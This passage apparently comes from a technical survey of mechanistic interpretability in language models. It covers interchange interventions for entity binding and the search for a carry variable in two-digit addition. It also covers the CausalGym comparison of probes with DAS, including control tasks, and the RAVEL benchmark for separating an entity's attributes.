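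The output "pie" alone can't establish that the vector holds a pointer, because "pie" is also the counterfactual's answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore used a counterfactual whose answer, "cod", does not appear in the base. The same swap did not produce "cod", as expected if the vector held a pointer with nothing to point to. One layer later, after retrieval, the swap did produce "cod".

They then combined the mechanisms in one causal model. If the three variables point to groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, the score for the answer in group $i$ is

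$$Y_i = w_{\mathrm{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\mathrm{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\mathrm{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}.$$

The first term is a bell curve centered on the stored position, with a width $\sigma$ that depends on that position's place in the list. The other two terms each favor a single group. The weights and the width come from fitting the formula to the results of swaps in Gemma-2-2B.

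The measure of fit is Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical probability distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap. On held-out combinations of the three positions, the combined model scored 0.95. Exact position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability. Replacing the bell curve with an exact position reduced the combined model's score to 0.85.

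Each distribution in this test is an average over 150 swaps, so a good fit can't show whether the model combines the three mechanisms on a single input or uses different ones on different inputs. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) allows for the second possibility and reports how often each mechanism determines the output.

Training also affects which mechanism a model uses. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) applied the same intervention to models trained only on text and models trained on both text and images, using lists of up to eight objects. The text-only models relied on position, while the models trained on both mostly matched the content of the question. Matching content should work better on lists longer than those in training, because the model doesn't have to count.

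A list with one fact per person is still simpler than ordinary text, which may give several facts about the same person in different sentences. For such text, *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) proposes a grid in which each cell stands for one entity and one relation. A list position alone would not be enough to find the answer, because the answer also depends on which relation the question is about.

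## Arithmetic and the search for intermediate sums

Schoolchildren add two-digit numbers from right to left. To add 17 and 25, they add 7 and 5 to get 12, write down the 2, carry the 1, and add it to the tens digits to get 4. The carry is a natural candidate for a causal variable because this method can't produce the right tens digit without it. A language model instead writes its answer from left to right, so it has to account for the carry before or when it writes the ones digit.

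### The carry hypothesis

In their 2025 benchmark, Mueller and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 2B use the schoolbook method. If the two numbers have tens digits $X_{10}$ and $Y_{10}$ and ones digits $X_1$ and $Y_1$, the high-level causal model is

$$C = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } X_1+Y_1 \ge 10\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad \text{ones digit} = (X_1+Y_1) \bmod 10, \qquad \text{leading digits} = X_{10}+Y_{10}+C.$$

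The paper's main text says that a carry occurs when the ones digits sum to more than 10, but the correct condition is 10 or more. Under the paper's rule, 17 + 23 would equal 30.

Suppose the base is 17 + 25 and the counterfactual is 30 + 47. The carry is 1 in the base and 0 in the counterfactual, where the ones digits sum to 7. Replacing the base's carry with the counterfactual's changes the tens digit from 4 to 3 and leaves the ones digit unchanged, so the answer should go from 42 to 32. If the language model still outputs 42, the swap had no effect, and if it outputs 77, the swap copied the counterfactual's whole answer.

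At each layer, the researchers tried the last token of the second number and the last token of the prompt, and kept the better score. They tested only problems that the models answer correctly without intervention. The table gives IIA in percent, first averaged over layers and then at the best layer.

| Method | Llama-3.1 8B | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 54 / 65 | 31 / 35 |
| Binary masking | 47 / 58 | 33 / 43 |
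| Masking on principal components | 37 / 56 | 32 / 44 |
| Masking on SAE features | 38 / 55 | 32 / 44 |
| Full vector | 35 / 45 | 29 / 35 |

Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma results as no better than chance and see only weak signs of success in Llama. DAS does not score highest on Gemma, possibly because they limited it to 16 dimensions, while a mask can select any number of coordinates.

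### What a swap could score without a carry

Half of the test pairs use a random counterfactual. The carry differs between the two inputs in about half of these, so a swap that did nothing would get the other half right. The remaining test pairs reverse the carry and keep much else the same, as with base 17 + 75 and counterfactual 11 + 71. (The main text's example and the appendix both show this reversal, although the main text describes the carry as unchanged.) A swap that did nothing would fail on all of these pairs, so it would score about 25% on the whole test, and Gemma's scores are not far above that.

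Another problem is that a swap can pass on some carry-reversing pairs by copying the counterfactual's whole answer. For example, removing the carry from 17 + 75 changes 92 to 82, which is also the answer to the counterfactual, 11 + 71. If all these pairs follow the same pattern, copying the answer would succeed on every one of them and fail on nearly all the random ones, scoring about 50% overall. Llama's best full-vector score, 45, is close to this.

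The appendix gives a similar reason for doubting the Llama result. On carry-reversing pairs, the carry seems to appear in the middle layers at the last token. Mueller and colleagues think this is probably the tens digit of the answer, which correlates perfectly with the carry in these pairs. On random pairs, where the correlation disappears, they report "total failure". The best DAS score of 65 is therefore weak evidence for a carry. A swap could average 65 by succeeding on every carry-reversing pair and on only 30% of the random ones. Doing nothing would have scored about 50% on the random pairs.

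### Reading a low score

Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it non-linearly, perhaps as something like the onion representations found in small recurrent networks. The scores are consistent with both explanations, because DAS and masking should fail in either case.

A low score could also mean that the model stores a more detailed quantity than the carry. Suppose Llama kept the full sum of the ones digits, 12, and used it to work out both digits of the answer. Swapping in the counterfactual's sum, 7, would then produce 37. The test counts only 32 as correct, so it would score this as a failure even though the model was adding digit by digit.

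Llama reads any number up to 999 as a single token, while Gemma splits numbers into digits. Mueller and colleagues think this probably explains Llama's higher scores. But splitting could have helped Gemma, since the schoolbook method of addition works on separate digits. The benchmark can't isolate the effect of tokenization, because the models also differ in size, training and skill (Llama answers 96% of the additions correctly and Gemma 65%), and Gemma has to produce two or three correct tokens where Llama needs only one.

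### Addition by many small rules

Evidence that the models add in some other way would strengthen the case against a carry. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each favor certain answers. The study tested Llama-3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on short prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

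"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" identified the components of Llama-3 8B that matter for arithmetic by replacing each component's output, one at a time, with its output on another randomly chosen problem. When all the other components were set to their average outputs, the model retained 96% of its original performance, measured by the score it gave the correct answer. The components that produced the answer were mostly MLPs in the second half of the network. An MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token's vector separately, and each of its neurons adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the model to keep answering correctly.

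Many of these neurons followed recognizable rules. One in layer 24 was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of those answers. Other rules depended on one operand, such as whether the first number is even. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems covered by that rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other problems.

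If one rule favored results from 40 to 45 and another favored results ending in 2, together they would pick out 42 as the answer to 17 + 25. This process needs no carry, so the bag of heuristics predicts the weak result on Llama. It doesn't rule out a carry, though, because the researchers chose the categories of rules and tested them by deleting neurons. Deleting neurons shows that they matter but doesn't test competing hypotheses about the quantity they encode. Nikankin and colleagues also caution that models which split numbers into digits might work differently, so their results are weak evidence about Gemma.

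### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a more orderly mechanism for GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1 8B. They found that these models represent a number $a$ approximately as

$$\mathbf{h}_a = C\,\big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\,\big]^\top,$$

where $C$ is a fitted matrix. Each period $T$ works like a dial that makes one full turn every $T$ numbers. Together with the straight-line term $a$, the dials form a generalized helix. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles on each dial, which Kantamneni and Tegmark call the Clock algorithm. For 17 + 25, this gives:

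| Period | Angle of 17 | Angle of 25 | Sum | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 360° = 0° | even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | remainder 2 after division by 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 432° = 72° | ends in 2 |
| 100 | 61.2° | 90° | 151.2° | 42 |

The dial with period 10 goes past a full turn, which is where a child would carry the 1. The extra turn is lost, but no carry is needed because the slowest dial already reads 42. The faster dials make the reading more precise, since neighboring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the slowest dial but 36° apart on the one with period 10. Under this mechanism, we would also expect a search for the carry to fail.

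To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on problems such as 60 + 25 and replaced the vector at the first number with the fitted helix for a different number, such as 17. They measured how much this raised the logit (a token's score before the model converts scores to probabilities) of the new answer, 42. Inserting the real vector for the new number raised the logit by 8.34 on average at the best layer. The helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the same number of principal components and 3.09 for a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not have this effect, so the helix doesn't succeed just because it can fit any data.

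These swaps show how GPT-J represents its input numbers. The evidence for the addition step comes from the last token, where a helix for the sum $a+b$ could replace the real vector. At some layers, this nine-term helix worked better than 27 principal components. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 appear to build it from the helices for $a$ and $b$, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the operation that combines the angles, so the Clock algorithm remains partly a conjecture.

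It is also least certain for the models in the carry experiment. The helix for the sum had less effect in Llama-3.1 8B than in the other two models, and the paper suggests this may be because Llama uses a different type of MLP. Models that split numbers into digits, as Gemma does, need extra steps to combine the digits.

The two proposals are closer than their titles suggest, and neither includes a carry. A neuron that responds to even numbers or to a range of results could be responding to one of the Clock's periodic features. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that a model may use other methods alongside the Clock, while Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as part of a more complex mechanism. They disagree mainly about whether the full mechanism counts as an algorithm.

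### Where a carry could still be

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used DAS on Llama for ordinary addition and for questions such as which month is three months after January. Just before the MLP in layer 18, the starting month and the number of months to add occupied separate, low-dimensional subspaces at the last token. Just after the MLP, swapping activations could change the answer itself. The pattern held across all the paper's tasks, which suggests that this one MLP does much of the calculation. If so, a carry might exist only inside the MLP, and the benchmark would miss it by swapping only the residual stream between layers.

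Some models also appear to treat digits separately, as the schoolbook method requires. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identified groups of MLP neurons for each digit position in three-digit sums, and swapping one group changed only the corresponding digit of the answer. But the experiment excluded problems with carries, so it does not show how the digits interact.

*The Shape of Addition* (2026) looked for carries directly in models from the Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families, using sums of three long numbers. Its probes read the incoming carry most clearly in the later layers, while the signal in the middle layers was less stable. In an analysis of one digit position in Qwen3-4B, 657 of 705 errors were off by exactly one, the error a wrong carry would produce. A carry may be more useful to these models, which write long answers digit by digit, than to Llama when it produces "42" in one step. The errors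 are consistent with a carry that affects the output, but the probes alone can't establish that the models use the signal the probes read.

### Different steps for different inputs

A model might also use a carry on some problems and not on others. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pislar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) introduces a way to express such hypotheses by combining several causal models into one that selects its intermediate variable based on the input. To sum three numbers, for instance, a combined model could start by adding the first two on some inputs and the last two on others.

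On some inputs, the combined model can also compute the answer directly, without an intermediate variable. This option is always faithful to the network but explains nothing, so Pislar and colleagues also measure a hypothesis's strength, the number of inputs it explains with an intermediate variable. In experiments with GPT-2 small on arithmetic and Boolean logic, combined models explained more inputs than single models at every level of faithfulness.

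This approach makes no prediction about the carry. Llama might use the carry on only some problems, which could explain the carry's middling scores, but the failure on random pairs makes this less likely.

### Later attempts

A 2025 competition based on the benchmark produced one new result for the carry. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that a featurizer combining an orthogonal projection with a simple non-linear function averaged 53 across Llama's layers and reached 65 at the best one. These scores are about the same as those of DAS, although the new method beat DAS on other tasks. The team that built this featurizer also built a more flexible non-linear one but has no carry score for it. The result doesn't rule out a non-linear carry, since the method tested covers only one kind of non-linearity.

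*Parasite Features* (2026) confirms that rotations fail to align Llama-3.1 8B with the carry, even though the model answers over 99% of the problems correctly. It then uses the carry as one of two examples of "parasite features", its term for features that let an alignment succeed through spurious pathways. The other example is a deliberately nonsensical grammar task that links unrelated features. If a future method reached a high IIA on the carry, researchers would therefore also have to show that its swaps act through the steps Llama normally uses to add.

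Carries are easier to find in a network that passes them from one step to the next. *PLOT* (2026) searched for the three internal carries in the successive hidden states of a small recurrent network that adds two four-bit binary numbers. Swapping principal components gave an IIA of 0.90 when it searched all the states at once, and 0.94 when it first chose one state for each carry. Interchange interventions can thus detect carries in this kind of network. Llama has no such sequence of steps when it produces a two-digit answer as a single token.

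## CausalGym and the comparison of probes with interventions

Any model that reliably chooses between "is" and "are" has to keep track of whether the subject is singular or plural. Grammar has many such two-valued variables. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) used them to build a benchmark that compares linear probes, the usual tool for studying grammar in language models, with directions trained by intervention. They tested nine models from the Pythia family, which range from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text in the same order.

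### From a sentence pair to a score

CausalGym's sentences come from SyntaxGym, which tests whether a model assigns higher probability to grammatical continuations than to ungrammatical ones. An interchange intervention needs two grammatical inputs, so Arora and colleagues kept only the grammatical versions. Each SyntaxGym test has fewer than 50 items, too few for training, so they turned the tests into templates and mixed words from different items. This produced 28 tasks, and they added one of their own.

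In one task, the base is "The author near the senators", which should continue with "is", and the counterfactual is "The authors near the senators", which should continue with "are". The causal variable is the number of the subject. The intervention exchanges part of the two inputs' residual-stream vectors, $\mathbf{h}_b$ and $\mathbf{h}_c$, at the same layer and word. It has the same form as the swap in DAS, but with a single direction $\mathbf{a}$ of length 1:

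$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h}_b + (\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{h}_c - \mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{h}_b)\,\mathbf{a}.$$

If the base vector has a component of −2 along $\mathbf{a}$ and the counterfactual vector has a component of 3, the swap adds $5\mathbf{a}$. One direction should be enough for a variable with two values, and a two-class probe provides exactly one.

The benchmark measures the effect with the *log odds-ratio*. Write $y_b$ and $y_c$ for the correct next words of the base and the counterfactual, $p$ for the model's probabilities on the base, and $p'$ for its probabilities after the swap. Then

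$$\mathrm{Odds} = \log\left(\frac{p(y_b)}{p(y_c)}\cdot\frac{p'(y_c)}{p'(y_b)}\right).$$

Suppose "is" was 10 times as likely as "are" before the swap, and "are" is 4 times as likely as "is" afterward. The score is then ln 40, or about 3.7. A swap with no effect scores 0.

Unlike IIA, which records only whether the answer is right, this score measures how far the odds moved. A swap that reduced the odds of "is" from 1,000:1 to 5:1 would score about 5.3, although the model would still choose "is". The score has no upper limit, so a swap can push the model further toward "are" than the counterfactual sentence does.

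### Seven directions compared

DAS trains $\mathbf{a}$ on counterfactual outputs. For the linear probe, $\mathbf{a}$ is the probe's weight vector, and for PCA it is the first principal component. The difference of means is the average vector for one class, such as singular subjects, minus the average for the other. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) multiplies that difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which gives more weight to directions along which vectors of the same class vary little. The k-means method sorts the vectors into two clusters without using labels and takes the difference between the cluster centers. The seventh method uses a random direction.

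Each method had 400 training examples per task and 100 separate test examples from the same templates. Arora and colleagues took the score at the best word position in each layer and averaged these scores over layers, because information that affects the output has to be somewhere in every layer. The table shows the log odds-ratio averaged over all 29 tasks, along with the full-vector baseline.

| Model | Task accuracy | DAS | Probe | Difference of means | PCA | LDA | Full vector |
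|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.62 | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 1.40 |
| 31M | 0.74 | 5.82 | 2.22 | 1.80 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 2.44 |
| 70M | 0.77 | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.12 | 1.16 | 0.11 | 2.81 |
| 160M | 0.82 | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.23 | 1.26 | 0.12 | 3.17 |
| 410M | 0.86 | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.22 | 2.15 | 0.34 | 4.16 |
| 1B | 0.86 | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 2.07 | 0.29 | 4.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.88 | 9.58 | 3.48 | 3.06 | 1.96 | 0.37 | 4.11 |
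| 2.8B | 0.88 | 8.88 | 3.72 | 3.19 | 1.93 | 0.31 | 4.38 |
| 6.9B | 0.89 | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 1.81 | 0.27 | 4.20 |

DAS has the largest effect at every size, followed by the probe and the difference of means. The k-means scores are within 0.07 of PCA's, and random directions never score above 0.05.

LDA's near-zero scores are surprising for a method that uses labels. They probably arise because a good direction for telling two classes apart can be a poor one for moving a vector between them. Suppose the class averages differ by 1 along one coordinate and by 0.1 along another, and the variances within each class are 1 and 0.001. The second coordinate separates the classes by about three standard deviations and the first by only one, so LDA's direction lies almost entirely along the second. But a swap in that direction moves the vector by only about 0.11.

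This may also explain why the probe's score depends so much on its settings. In the 70M model, penalizing the sum of the squared weights raised the probe's effect from 1.72 to as much as 2.70. Arora and colleagues leave the reason open, but a strong penalty pulls the probe's weights toward the difference of means. In the 14M model, the strongest penalty they tried gave an effect of 1.05, close to the 1.04 for the difference of means.

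### An effect larger than the real one

In the 6.9B model, DAS has an effect of 9.95 with one direction, while replacing the full vector has an effect of only 4.20. This is the most puzzling comparison in the table, because replacing the full vector transfers everything the counterfactual has at that position, including the variable.

On the task with the author and the senators, the methods score similarly, with DAS at 4.93, the full vector at 4.56 and the probe at 4.16. The large gaps are on other tasks, such as one that contrasts "While the lawyers lost the plans", which needs another clause, with "The lawyers lost the plans", which can end there. On that task, DAS scores 18.25, the full vector 5.42 and the probe 2.52.

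DAS has an effect even where the model fails. One task requires the model to retain, across four embedded clauses, whether a sentence began with "I know that" or "I know what". The 6.9B model gets 52% of these right, where guessing gives 50%. Swapping the full vector scores 0.32 and the probe scores about the same, as we would expect if the model has largely lost this information, but DAS scores 4.44.

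### Making the model say "dog" or "give"

Wu and colleagues had already found in their Alpaca study that a trained intervention can push a model toward irrelevant words. Arora and colleagues made checking for this routine by adapting *control tasks* from research on probes. A control task keeps the sentences and their division into two classes but replaces the correct next words with arbitrary ones. For example, "John walked because" should continue with "he" and "Jane walked because" with "she", but the control task replaces these targets with "dog" and "give".

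No language model has learned to predict "give" after "Jane walked because". If an intervention that changes John to Jane makes "give" more likely than "dog", training the intervention must have produced the effect.

A single direction can do this by combining two unrelated ones. Let $\mathbf{u}$ be a direction that distinguishes the vectors for John and Jane, and let $\mathbf{w}$ be a direction at right angles to it that makes "give" more likely than "dog". Suppose the vectors for the two sentences differ by $4\mathbf{u}$. If training finds $\mathbf{a} = (\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{w})/\sqrt{2}$, the swap adds $2\mathbf{u} + 2\mathbf{w}$. The second term pushes the model toward "give", although Jane's vector contains no more of $\mathbf{w}$ than John's. The reverse swap subtracts the same amount and pushes the model toward "dog". This can happen whenever the vector contains the distinction somewhere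 and some direction affects the output.

A method's *selectivity* is its effect on the real task minus its effect on the control task, computed at each layer and word position before taking the best position.

| Model | DAS | Probe | Difference of means | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 | 1.58 |
| 31M | 2.75 | 2.63 | 2.03 | 2.63 |
| 70M | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.15 | 2.77 |
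| 160M | 2.93 | 3.27 | 2.34 | 3.36 |
| 410M | 3.96 | 4.20 | 3.33 | 4.45 |
| 1B | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 | 4.29 |
| 1.4B | 2.99 | 4.08 | 3.21 | 4.40 |
| 2.8B | 2.57 | 4.15 | 3.31 | 4.67 |
| 6.9B | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 | 4.36 |

The correction removes most of DAS's lead. In the 6.9B model, DAS's effect on the control tasks must average at least 9.95 − 2.48 = 7.47 at the positions where it did best on the real tasks, which is three quarters of its real-task effect. After the correction, the probe scores higher than DAS in models of 160M parameters and up, and the difference of means does so in models of 1.4B and up. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from its access to the model's outputs during training.

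This doesn't mean that the probe's directions are closer to the variable the model uses. The control task only renames the two classes, so a probe learns the same direction for both tasks and is never trained to produce "dog" or "give". DAS trains a new direction for the control task. Its success there shows what the training can do, but the direction it learned for the real task may still be the right one. The difference between the two scores doesn't measure how much of the real-task effect DAS found and how much it created.

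The control words also aren't neutral, which is probably why many selectivity scores are higher than the effects they correct. In one task, "What the young man did was" should continue with a verb such as "make", but "give" fits just as well. If the control assigns "give" to the other sentence, a swap that transfers the real grammatical variable also pushes the model toward the wrong control word, which raises the selectivity score. On this task in the 6.9B model, the full vector has an effect of 5.81 but a selectivity of 12.71. The ranking stays the same without this task and a longer version of it, with 6.9B averages of about 3.31 for the probe, 2.76 for the difference of means and 2.51 for DAS.

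The full vector has the highest selectivity in models with 160M parameters or more. It does well partly because the two sentences in each pair differ only in the variable under test, so there is little else for it to disturb. CausalGym therefore shows which directions affect grammar, but not whether a direction isolates one variable from others. The benchmark is also favorable to probes because it mostly tests variables that the models use, so it can't show how often a probe reads information that a model ignores.

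### How the mechanisms change during training

Arora and colleagues studied two tasks using copies of the Pythia 1B model that its developers had saved at many points during training.

The first involves negative polarity items, words such as "any" that normally need a negation or something similar earlier in the sentence. "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can continue with "any", but the same sentence beginning with "The" needs "some". In the finished model, the difference between "No" and "The" affected the vector at "that" in early layers, at "has" in middle layers and at "landed" in later layers. At training step 1,000, swaps had an effect only at the first word and at "landed". Swaps at "has" had an effect by step 2,000, and swaps at "that" by step 3,000.

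The second task involves a filler–gap dependency, in which a word such as "who" appears early and leaves an empty place where it would normally go. "My friend reported who the uncle forged the painting with the help of" is complete, while the version with "that" still needs a word such as "him" at the end. By step 2,000, swaps worked at "who" or "that", at the following "the" and at the last word. They worked at the main verb only after step 10,000.

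In both tasks, the model first moved information directly from the changed word to the end of the sentence, and later began passing it through intermediate positions. Arora and colleagues describe this as learning in discrete stages. Probes and DAS largely identified the same positions as important, which matters because DAS found some effect even in the untrained model. The evidence is stronger for the order of the changes than for their suddenness, because the saved copies of the model are at least 1,000 training steps apart.

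Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, later swapped whole vectors in the same model and found a more gradual change, with filler–gap scores rising steadily from step 1,000 to the final step, 143,000. Embedded questions ("The man knows who the teacher liked") were close to their final scores by step 4,000. Pseudo-clefts ("Who the dancer is listening to is"), which are about 15 times rarer in a sample of English text, were still below their final scores at step 10,000. These results are compatible with the earlier finding, because scores can rise steadily while the model starts to use new positions.

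Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, followed filler–gap directions in a small model trained on about as many words as a child hears by age 12. Their results suggest that the model may develop a mechanism shared between questions and fronted objects ("The author, the teacher liked"), but only after far more input than children need.

### Stricter controls in later work

CausalGym's templates and score became a standard setup for studying grammar inside language models, but later researchers changed the controls. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, trained a direction on one or more constructions and tested it on others in Pythia models. At every word position in single-clause sentences, the directions transferred significantly better to other filler–gap constructions than to either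 of two controls. One control was subject–verb agreement. The other used verbs with and without objects and had the same continuations as a filler–gap task ("." or "him"), so a direction that made a period more likely on every input would have worked on it too.

These controls don't fully exclude the combined direction described above. A direction that detects a filler along $\mathbf{u}$ and pushes toward a period along $\mathbf{w}$ would transfer to any construction that marks fillers in the same way, and would fail on both controls. So successful transfer is better evidence that the constructions share a representation than that the model uses that representation through this direction.

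Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) used a version of the "dog" control in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, a study of fifteen languages and four models. They trained directions on real continuations, then measured their effect on "dog" and "run". The directions transferred to other languages significantly better than to these words. This control is easier to pass than CausalGym's because the directions are never trained on the arbitrary words. In a second test, with new but grammatical continuations, transfer was again mostly above the controls. This is better evidence that the directions don't merely push toward the words used in training.

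*Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026) keeps the retraining but, for its control, swaps the two correct continuations in each pair instead of using arbitrary words. It reports only the difference between the real and control scores. This avoids the problem that an arbitrary word such as "give" fits some sentences better than others. But if a model already uses the variable, training on the control has to overcome that existing use, so the difference may be larger than it would be with unrelated words.

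CausalGym tests DAS on new sentences that reuse words from its training data. Kumon and Yanaka tested it on sentences whose vocabulary did not overlap with the training data. DAS scores fluctuated considerably in this test, while swapping whole components gave consistent results.

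## RAVEL and the separation of an entity's attributes

In CausalGym, the two sentences of a pair differ only in the variable under test, so a swap between them changes little else. Most hidden vectors carry more information that a swap could change. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so when a prompt begins with "Paris", the model computes the vector at that token without access to the question that follows. The vector may therefore encode the city's continent, country, language and timezone all at once. RAVEL, the benchmark that Huang and colleagues published in 2024, tests whether a method can find a feature for one of these attributes that can be changed without affecting the others.

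### Entities, attributes and prompts

| Entity type | Entities | Prompt templates | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | 150 | country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, timezone |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | 100 | award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender |
| Verb | 986 | 60 | definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular form |
| Physical object | 563 | 60 | biological category, color, size, texture |
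| Occupation | 799 | 50 | duty, gender bias, industry, work location |

Every entity has a value for every attribute of its type, and the attributes of a city are related in different ways. A city's country determines its continent, but not the reverse. Its timezone is a good predictor of its country. Latitude and longitude are only weakly correlated, but both are numbers, so answers to questions about them look alike.

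An *attribute prompt* is text for the model to complete with an attribute's value, as in "Paris is in the continent of". Some are in JSON, a format for structured data, and some begin with solved examples. An *entity prompt* comes from Wikipedia and only mentions the entity, as in "Tokyo is a large city". The base is always an attribute prompt, but the counterfactual can be either kind. If a feature works when the counterfactual is an entity prompt, it can't depend on the counterfactual containing the same question as the base.

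RAVEL tests generalization in two ways. The first test splits the entities, using half for training, a quarter for tuning and a quarter for testing, with the same templates throughout. The second splits the templates in the same proportions and keeps the entities the same, so a method could memorize facts about particular cities.

Before testing, Huang and colleagues kept only the entities and templates that Llama2-7B handles best. The model correctly answers 97% of the questions about the remaining 800 cities and at least 94% of those about the other entity types.

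### Scoring a swap

Let $E$ be the base entity, $E'$ the counterfactual entity, and $A_E$ the correct value of attribute $A$ for $E$. A method proposes a feature $F$ for $A$. Write $b_A$ for a base prompt that asks about $A$, and $c$ for the counterfactual prompt. The benchmark then measures two shares of successful swaps:

$$\mathrm{Cause}(A)=\Pr\big[\mathcal{N}_{F\leftarrow c}(b_A)=A_{E'}\big]$$

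$$\mathrm{Iso}(A)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}\sum_{A^*\neq A}\Pr\big[\mathcal{N}_{F\leftarrow c}(b_{A^*})=A^*_{E}\big]$$

*Cause* is the share of questions about $A$ whose answer changes to the counterfactual entity's value. *Iso* (for isolation) is the share of questions about the other attributes whose answer stays correct for the base entity. The *Disentangle* score is the average of *Cause* and *Iso*.

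In this example, Paris is the base, Tokyo is the counterfactual and continent is the target attribute. To keep the example small, language is the only other attribute.

| What the swap moves | "Paris is in the continent of" | "People in Paris speak" | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent only | Asia | French | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Everything | Asia | Japanese | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
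| Nothing | Europe | French | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Language only | Europe | Japanese | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A Disentangle score of 0.5 is therefore a poor result. On the real data, a swap that did nothing would score about 48%, because its Cause would be near zero and its Iso would be about 95%, the rate at which Llama2-7B answers correctly anyway.

### Results on Llama2-7B

The scores below are percentages averaged over all attributes and the five entity types. All swaps take place at the last token of the entity's name.

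| Method | Held-out entities | Held-out templates |
|---|---|---|
| Full vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe (RLAP) | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Binary masking | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task masking | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Four of the eight methods score about 49% or less on unseen entities, roughly what a method would score by changing nothing. The sparse autoencoder sometimes gets its score by changing very little. Swapping its feature for a city's language changed the language in only 5.0% of cases and left the other attributes correct in 91.8%. Swapping the full vector scores below 48% because it disturbs the other attributes and doesn't always transfer the intended one.

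DAS and masking lead the table. Multi-task training helps DAS by 3.6 points on new entities and 8.3 on new templates.

The averages hide large differences between entity types. On unseen entities, multi-task DAS scores 73.4 for cities but only 49.5 for verbs, where its Cause is 8.8 and its Iso 90.2. Ordinary DAS has the opposite problem with verbs. Its feature for the past tense changed the past tense 92.0% of the time but left the other attributes correct only 11.9% of the time. Each of the 986 verbs has its own past tense, so the vector may encode which verb it is, and later layers may compute the past tense from that. Swapping the feature would then swap the whole verb, including its other attributes.

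Some failures probably have more to do with where the vectors were swapped than with the featurizer. No method changed an unseen laureate's birth year in more than 2.3% of swaps, not even PCA, whose swaps tend to be large. Huang and colleagues swapped the laureates' vectors at layer 7, where the year may not yet be available in a form that a swap can transfer.

### Larger features

A method can usually raise its Cause score by swapping more dimensions, but its Iso score then tends to fall. Huang and colleagues generally found this pattern when they varied the size of each method's features from about 1% to about 50% of the available dimensions. The extra dimensions carry parts of the attribute that a smaller feature missed, along with parts of other attributes. Swapping no dimensions or all of them gives an average of the two scores no higher than 50%, so a method has to swap only some of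 them to do better.

Two methods can reach nearly the same Disentangle score with quite different features. For unseen cities, DAS scores 62.1 and multi-task masking scores 61.8. DAS changes the target attribute more often (73.0% against 59.9%), while masking disturbs the other attributes less (an Iso score of 63.8 against 51.3).

On unseen cities, multi-task DAS scores 57.1 on Cause, 16 points below ordinary DAS, and 89.8 on Iso, 38 points above it. It was the best method in the original study, but it still failed to change the target attribute in more than 40% of swaps. It did well with as little as 4% of the 4,096 dimensions, although subspaces of 512 or 2,048 dimensions worked best for most attributes.

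### Separation across layers

The features that multi-task DAS found for a city's country in early layers did not work on unseen cities. Features from layer 8 onward changed the country fairly reliably, but Iso was at first only about 0.5. It rose to 0.8 by layer 16, where the Disentangle score peaked. Huang and colleagues conclude that Llama2-7B gradually separates the attributes as it processes the name.

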